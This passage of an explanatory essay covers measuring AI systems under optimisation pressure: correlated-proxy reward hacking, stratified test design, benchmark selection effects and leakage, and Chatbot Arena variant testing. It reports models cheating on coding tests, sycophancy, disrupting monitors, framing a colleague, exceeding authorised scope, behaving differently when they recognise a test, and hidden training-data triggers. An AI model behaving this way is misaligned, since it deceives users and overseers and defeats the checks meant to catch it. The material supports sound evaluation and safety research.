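*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as a chatbot before reward training or a typical human driver. A reward is a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

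In their traffic simulation, the target was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. After optimisation, the automated cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone behind them waited. The definition excludes cases where the proxy rises but the target doesn't change, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues.

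Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let *G* be the new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and *G̃* its gain in average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde{G}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the average of *w* − 1 under the new policy, where *w* is the importance weight used to adapt the base policy's data to the new policy. With these weights, the effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by 1 + χ².

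If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but χ² to 4, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees any true gain. The bound also holds only if the new policy avoids anything the base policy never does.

They therefore trained policies to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The usual penalty for chatbots limits the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action in each situation. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up and lead to very different situations, and the new penalty takes this into account. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

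| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The new penalty helped a lot in insulin dosing, where the usual one did no better than the base policy. For the chatbot, the two penalties' results differ by less than the spread between runs. All these figures somewhat overstate what a developer could expect in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer relying on a proxy usually can't measure.

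Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended the idea by training against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their policies did better in that worst case and about as well on the actual true reward. They also found that policies trained by the original method sometimes reached situations the base policy never did, because the component that estimates *w* had too little training. Both methods still require knowing *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each task and acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose one.

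Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point can also prevent improvement. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports coding experiments in which a heavier KL penalty suppressed cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to sound like a lawyer. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The training data were 476 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

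The average true reward stayed nearly flat even though accuracy fell sharply. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On 320 separate questions, the model at first answered 90% and got 50% right, for an average of 0.50 − 0.40, or 0.10. After training it answered 10.9% and got 7.2% right, for an average of about 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the average true reward fell by only 0.07, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as far fewer right ones.

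The trained model may have stopped giving verdicts because it ran out of room, rather than because it learned to avoid committing itself. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until many had no room for a verdict. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot separate the two explanations without a longer limit. On the roughly 35 questions the trained model answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but the interval for the later figure runs from 49% to 79%. The study also used only one model, one random seed and one set of reward weights.

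The legal study's proxy was poor from the beginning. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards stayed near zero throughout training, and the proxy would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if the correlation under the original model was positive. The experiments with gold scores are therefore better evidence that a good proxy can fail when it is optimised. The legal study is more useful as a warning about measurement, since someone who looked only at the average true reward would have thought that training had done little harm.

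### Whether better rewards reduce the problem

Rewards that check the answer usually do better than rewards for its appearance. In experiments on chart questions, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Rewards that depended on the answer produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

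*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares flawed rewards with an exact one. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by an access-control program, which allows or blocks actions according to ten features. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer could work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. Training on the exact reward raised the true score on new programs from 0.731 to 0.871.

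Another version of the reward checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. That reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The harm recurred in all ten repeat runs, but its size varied, and three of the results were within two standard errors of zero. Errors that didn't change the ranking of explanations did no harm, even when they came from a language model judge.

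The kind of error in a checker can matter more than the number of errors. Researchers disagree about whether training with program-checked rewards amplifies cheating or only preserves what the model already did. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that both can happen. They trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on most questions, training tended to favour that answer. A wrong answer accepted on only a few questions became less common, because the checker penalised it on all the others. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. It is still a hypothesis that these results hold for large models.

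Ordinary coding tasks with automatic tests can be fairly safe. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on tasks that nobody had made easy to cheat on. The models then cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of programming problems designed to tempt them, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded cheating. But automatic tests can only reward what they check. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors. Small models often copied the slow reference program instead. A stronger model did this less, but still left the most important operations unoptimised until the developers gave such answers no reward.

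*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker with automatically generated wrong answers before training begins. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) took a similar approach with learned reward models, training them on inputs designed to fool them. Chatbots trained with these reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers, though that judge is itself a proxy. Developers can also retrain a reward model on ratings of the latest answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

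### What to monitor during optimisation

The most informative check is to have experts grade a random sample of the system's current answers. If the invented company shows customers the best of 16, a sample of 100 returned answers would contain about 15 wrong ones. The reward model would still score 95% on its old test, however many pairs that test included. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used such labels to correct the training, which reduced cheating and raised correctness in simple simulated tasks. Labels that feed into training become part of the reward, so a developer needs separate ones for monitoring.

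The developer can then plot the proxy and the target against training time, using the same questions at each point. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began to cheat as the true reward levelled off or dropped, so if the proxy rises while the target stays flat, the developer already has reason to stop and read the answers. The plot should separate right answers, wrong answers and refusals, since an average hid the collapse of the legal model. The measure of the target also has to be independent of the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect empty legal style, but it depended mostly on length, which the reward also favoured, and after training nearly every answer scored close to the maximum. User approval similarly affected both the reward and the evaluation of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

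Distance from the base policy is easy to track but harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Performance can also fall while the distance is small. Early in the legal model's training, accuracy on a small held-out set fell from 50% to 33% while the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that optimisation can exploit an error close to the original behaviour, and gives an example from a production system whose model was not retrained. A revised prompt adopted the vocabulary an automatic judge preferred, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not identify defects more precisely. A sudden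 increase in distance is a good reason to collect new labels, but they can also be needed when the distance is small.

Some of this checking can happen before optimisation starts. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking at examples with extreme rewards. At the invented company, nearly all of the ten highest-scoring answers out of 1,000 ordinary ones would be wrong, and an expert could discover this in an afternoon.

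## Building a test distribution that can show a proxy failing

If the expert had read ten random answers instead of the ten highest-scoring ones, the chance of seeing even one that the reward model overrated would have been only about 10%. Reading the highest-scoring answers worked because somebody had thought about where the fault would appear.

To reveal that a system pursues a proxy, a test must include distinguishing cases, in which pursuing the proxy leads to different behavior than pursuing the target. These cases may be rare in ordinary use, so evaluators have to look for them and then keep them from distorting the overall result. They can do both by dividing the test into strata, groups of cases that they define in advance and report separately.

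### The procedure

Suppose the software company will use the support assistant only if at most 10% of its approved answers are wrong. The company could build a test as follows.

1. State the use. Record who will use the system and for what, which version the test covers, what counts as an error and how many errors are acceptable.
2. List the strata. For each proxy used to train or score the system, ask where it would part from the target. Raters' approval fails on questions that raters can't check, and "repeat the manual" fails where the manual is out of date.
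3. Estimate each stratum's share of deployment by sorting a random sample of logged questions.
4. Oversample the distinguishing cases, so that each stratum has enough of them to give a useful error rate.
5. Report the error rate, the number of cases and the margin of error for every stratum.
6. Compute the overall error over a range of plausible mixes.

The strata have to depend on the question, not on the assistant's answer. If the testers call a question hard because the assistant got it wrong, the error rate on hard questions will be 100% by definition. The testers also have to define the strata by features they can recognise in the log, or they won't be able to estimate each stratum's share.

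### How many cases to collect

To measure an error rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

random cases from the stratum. The assistant gets 40% of hard questions wrong, so measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 hard questions. If only 5% of questions are hard, a purely random test would need about 7,400 questions to include that many. The company may still have to look through 7,400 logged questions to find the hard ones, but sorting a question takes far less time than checking an answer. Measuring the 2% error on easy questions to within 1 point takes about 750 more, so the experts grade about 1,120 answers in all.

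The company has to guess the true rate before the test. Guessing 50% is safe because it gives the largest sample, about 385.

The 370 questions should be a random sample of the hard questions that customers ask. If the testers wrote the trickiest ones they could think of, the assistant might get 70% wrong, and a forecast based on that figure would be too pessimistic. Invented questions are still worth including, but in a separate stratum that doesn't count towards the forecast.

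Now let *q*ₛ be the share of stratum *s* in deployment, *r*ₛ its measured error rate and *n*ₛ its number of test cases. The overall error and its standard error are

$$R = \sum_s q_s r_s, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_s q_s^2\,\frac{r_s(1-r_s)}{n_s}}.$$

Weighting by deployment shares (importance weighting, in effect) undoes the oversampling. With 370 hard and 750 easy questions, the results are:

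| Share of hard questions in use | Overall error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | ±1.0 points |
| 10% | 5.8% | ±1.0 points |
| 20% | 9.6% | ±1.3 points |
| 30% | 13.4% | ±1.7 points |
| 50% | 21.0% | ±2.5 points |

The assistant meets the 10% limit only if fewer than about 21% of questions are hard, or fewer than about 18% if the upper end of the margin must also stay below 10%.

The share of hard questions is also an estimate. If the company sorts 400 logged questions and finds that 20% are hard, the true share could be from about 16% to 24%, so the company can't yet tell whether the assistant is good enough. It could sort more questions to narrow that range, or it could have staff answer some questions instead. If staff answered half of the hard questions, about 11% of the assistant's remaining questions would be hard, and its error rate would be about 6%.

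Oversampling hard questions loses little precision even if they turn out to be rare. With 1,000 graded answers split equally between easy and hard questions, the standard error is about 0.6 points if 5% of the target distribution is hard, the same as for 1,000 answers sampled at random. If half of it is hard, the standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the test of 950 easy and 50 hard questions.

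### How an inclusion rule moved ImageNet scores

Evaluators also have to decide which candidate cases are fit to include, and this apparently technical decision can change the result a great deal. The best-known demonstration is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set. They collected new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the site that supplied the originals. They then showed paid workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it was its selection frequency.

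The team assembled three test sets of 10,000 images each from this one pool, using a different rule for each, and removed any incorrect images they found. The last column shows the average change in accuracy from the original test, in percentage points.

| Rule for including an image | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
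| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The rules differed only in how readily people had to recognise an image, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. That is slightly more than the gap between the best and worst tested networks that came after AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the modern period of image recognition.

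To work out why accuracy fell on the first of these sets, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

*S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, drawn from distributions *D* and *D*′. With 10,000 images, sampling error could explain at most about one point of the drop. Newer models dropped less, which was evidence against adaptivity (the effect of years of tuning to the old test set) and left the change in distribution as the leading explanation.

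The images may have been harder only for models. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the old ones.

A company could make the same kind of change without noticing. Suppose half of its customers' questions are hard, and to get reliable answers it drops from its test any question on which two experts don't quickly agree. If this rule removes half of the hard questions and no easy ones, the measured error falls from 21% to under 15%. The excluded questions should be a stratum too, even if the company can report only how many there were.

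### Average cases and worst cases

An average-case test estimates how often a system fails in ordinary use, while a worst-case test looks for any situation that makes it fail. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out that developers' tests usually mix the two aims.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses an average-case test. OpenAI says it takes recent conversations, removes the old model's replies, has the new model write replacements and counts the failures. In a trial with GPT-5.4, the researchers looked at kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency in use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The paper reports that replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while deliberately challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

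Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, and OpenAI has explored using WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. Replays also miss anything users start doing after the release, and rare failures may not appear in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of not appearing in a simulation of that size.

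Worst-case tests are better suited to rare failures and to users who look for weaknesses. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker adapts over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Averages can be misleading because a persistent attacker gets many tries. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used instructions hidden in outside content such as web pages, up from 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 19% in 100 attacks and 88% in 1,000. Real attacks are not independent, so the actual chances may differ.

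A worst-case result can also hold for any deployment mix, as the minimax-regret theorem showed for mazes. But the guarantee depends on how well the search finds the worst cases, and finding a failure doesn't show how often it will occur. Comparisons between models can also be unfair. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) came from programs instructed to defeat earlier models, so those models naturally scored worse. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attacks it trained on.

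Which kind of test to use depends mainly on how much harm a failure does. If a wrong answer makes a customer write in again, the company needs to know the average error rate. If the assistant might tell a customer to run a command that deletes their files, the company should search for ways to make that happen, however unusual they are. A worst-case standard would be too strict for ordinary errors, because the worst mix of questions for the assistant is all hard ones, and it gets 40% of those wrong.

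Some worst-case tests are also good distinguishing cases. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its authorised scope to complete it. Finishing the task and respecting its limits usually go together, but here the model can't always do both. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Even if a model never fails in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 runs. OpenAI later added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

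A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, so even well-chosen cases can mislead. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's system card and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Realistic cases help, and OpenAI found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use.

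### The tests that GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed

OpenAI later explained how it had tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it. Its offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one.

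Each of these methods could miss sycophancy. A sycophantic model can still solve equations and refuse to help criminals. The A/B test measured users' clicks, their preferences between answers, and their patterns of use, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not asked its expert testers to look for it. It also had not yet made research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, part of its launch process.

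The update also combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' clicks and better use of memory and recent data. OpenAI had tested them separately, and each had looked beneficial, but those tests could not show how the changes would act together. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The list of uses was out of date as well. OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Such advice should have been its own stratum, because pleasing users and helping them are most likely to conflict there. Testers could have described the same rash plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and checked whether the model's opinion changed. They could then have distinguished agreement from good advice without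 having to define the perfect answer.

By the Sunday after the release, early use and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

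### Aligned in chat but not in agentic tasks

In the GPT-4o case, nobody had written the test that was needed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had both kinds of test and could see how far apart the results were. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early in a way that counted as a success. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

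The team tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tests, in which the model acts through tools instead of just answering, up to 70% of the misalignment measured before safety training remained. For example, a model that had misbehaved in half of its runs might still have done so in 35%.

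The safety training and the chat-like tests drew on much the same distribution. Anyone who used only those tests would have checked the safety training only on inputs like those it had used, and adding more chat questions would only have made them more confident. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, worked better. It reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

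In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the main finding with openly available models. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming contests they had made vulnerable to three cheats. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the only information about the cheats came from about 70,000 invented documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

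Broader misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows how often each Olmo model misbehaved after training with the documents. The "general questions" come from Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code. The average covers six tests, two of which found essentially no misbehavior.

| Model and run | General questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average |
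|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The first run's misalignment rate averaged 12.8%, but that figure doesn't describe any of its tests well. Question-and-answer tests alone would have put the rate at 2.5% to 5.5%, while the model framed a colleague in 65% of the runs that tested for it. A control version of Olmo 7B, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, also drifted towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain all of the increase, and its effect is less certain than the raw figure suggests. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the increase over the control was statistically significant.

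Grading also affected the results. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion as misalignment in these smaller models. They replaced the graders with a single stricter one that required clear signs of bad intent.

Other researchers left out the planted documents and prompts. They used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a more varied set of coding tasks that could be gamed. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings, but they showed almost no broader misalignment, either on the six tests from the Anthropic study or in open-ended conversation. Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, but it had also done that before training. The difference in results could come from the models, the missing documents or the variety of the cheats. Together, the three studies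 show that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave more widely, but not that it usually does.

### Looking for cues from the training data

A model may also do well on a test because the test lacks the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cues by pairing ordinary test questions with versions that resembled the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These misaligned answers were not limited to harmful recipes.

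Insecure code produced a larger effect. Even after training on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25% with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. In another experiment, the team trained the model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The rate with the coding instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate on standard questions. At a rate of 0.41%, a developer who sampled 100 answers would have about a 66% chance of seeing no failures, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

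Inoculation prompting could leave similar triggers behind. One set of models had learned to adopt a Hitler persona in certain circumstances, and training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely suppressed this. But the persona returned in nearly every answer when the test included that instruction, and sometimes even when the models were instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to what Anthropic did.

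Few testers would think of a fishing trip unless they knew about the recipes. Developers can search their training data for unusual or doubtful material and add its subject, format and wording to standard questions. Each version becomes a stratum, with the plain questions for comparison. An outside tester without access to the data has to guess, and trying a wide range of formats and settings improves the odds only somewhat.

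### When good behaviour carries over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

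To check whether the training had just covered the same subjects as the tests, the team trained another model using only new conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheats on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, though it still cheated often. The conversations alone were not enough, since the team found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked when they kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead.

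These results make it less likely that every new situation needs its own safety training, but each one still needs to be tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found that the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but it is far too weak for one test to replace another. Most results improved in the main experiment, but three of the 53 got significantly worse, which nobody could have known from the average gain.

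## What happens to results when developers select their own tests

Jagadeesh and colleagues reported the three results that got worse along with those that improved. If they had published only the 20 largest gains, every figure would have been true, but readers would have overestimated the average gain and not known about the losses. A selection effect is the part of a reported result that comes from choosing which tests, variants or settings to report.

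The vendor of the support assistant can influence its test results in many ways. It can choose a benchmark that suits the product and the mix of cases within a test, such as 5% hard questions instead of 50%. The maker of a misuse detector can similarly choose the base rate. The vendor can also test several variants of the assistant and release whichever does best, try different prompts and settings, and decide afterwards which results to publish.

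All of this can happen without bad faith. The vendor has to release some variant, and the one with the best score is a sensible choice. An engineer who gets a surprisingly bad result may look for a fault in the test and find one, but may not look as hard after a surprisingly good result. The problem arises when the vendor uses the same score both to choose the variant and to predict how well the product will work.

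### The best of several lucky scores

Suppose *n* variants are equally good, and each one's measured score differs from its true value by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score beats the true value by

$$\sigma\,e_n, \qquad e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of scoring below *z*. For the highest score to be *z*, one of the *n* variants has to score *z* and the other *n* − 1 have to score less.

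On the vendor's mix, the assistant's true error rate is 3.9%, and a test of 1,000 questions has a σ of about 0.61 percentage points. If every variant has that true error rate and answers its own random set of questions, the results are:

| Variants tested | Average gain of the best one | Error rate the vendor would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.0% |
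| 27 | 2.00σ | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 2.4% |

The first few variants add the most to the gain. A test with four times as many questions halves σ and therefore halves the gain. The gain is also smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because an easy set then helps them all.

In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true error rates have a standard deviation of τ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's measured advantage is real. If τ equals σ, the best of ten would have a reported error rate of about 2.6% and a true one of about 3.2%. Testing ten variants would give customers a better product, but the advertised error rate would still be too low.

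### Gains that survive a retest

A fresh test can expose a result that came from luck, but not one that came from a favourable mix of questions if the new test uses the same mix. Suppose a variant gets 1% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, while the original gets 2% and 40% wrong. On the vendor's mix, where 5% of questions are hard, the variant's error rate is 3.45% and the original's is 3.9%, so a large enough test would reliably show the variant to be better. At a help desk where half the questions are hard, the variant would be wrong 25.5% of the time and the original 21%.

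What happens to a high score therefore depends both on where it came from and on how someone repeats the test.

| Reason for the high score | Same questions again | New questions from the same source | Questions from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in how the model answered | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| A lucky draw of questions | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
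| Test questions in the training data | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain mostly disappears |
| A source that suits the system | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears if users ask other things |
| A better system | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

Leaked test questions are a separate problem from selection, because they can inflate a developer's score even if it runs only one test and publishes the result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leaks from optimising for a benchmark without its test examples. When given one problem from the HumanEval coding test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out others. Over many such trials, it reproduced 96% of the test's problems with their reference solutions. Marking every leaked example wrong cut the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models.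 That adjustment is severe, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.

### What developers report at a release

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A few were widespread, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Different developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities.

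These figures show how much freedom developers have, but not that they pick the benchmarks on which they score best. A company may be the only one to use a benchmark because it built the benchmark, because the benchmark is new, or because its product does something unusual. A researcher would need the scores that developers obtained but did not publish to distinguish these reasons from selection for high scores. Baack and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the benchmarks developers highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

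Developers can also converge on one test and leave the rest of a subject untested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases each used only one benchmark for social bias, BBQ. This makes the two models easy to compare, but readers learn nothing about the kinds of bias that BBQ omits.

Outside checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Readers usually can't work out why, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these settings,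 while the outsiders had supplied 16.6%.

A mismatch between published and reproduced results is, by itself, weak evidence that developers selected favorable tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published results for three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the same recipe drew different examples. On another, the official run had recorded empty answers from the Pythia model and scored them as zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores.

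Developers can also choose how to compare their models with rivals. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. Eight reran the rival models under one set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. So a developer that has spent weeks finding good settings for its own model may be comparing it with rivals tested under other conditions. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

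### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

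On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many variants before choosing one to release. Meta had 27 on the main site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 between January and March. The study found none from academic laboratories.

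Both sides of the argument that followed had a stake in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which submits models to the site, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors. Arena, which runs the site, was defending its own product. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could do such testing, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

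The main disagreement was about the size of the gain. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. With normally distributed scores, those figures would require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the choice of spread was arbitrary and determined the answer. The objection is sound, as the two figures illustrate.

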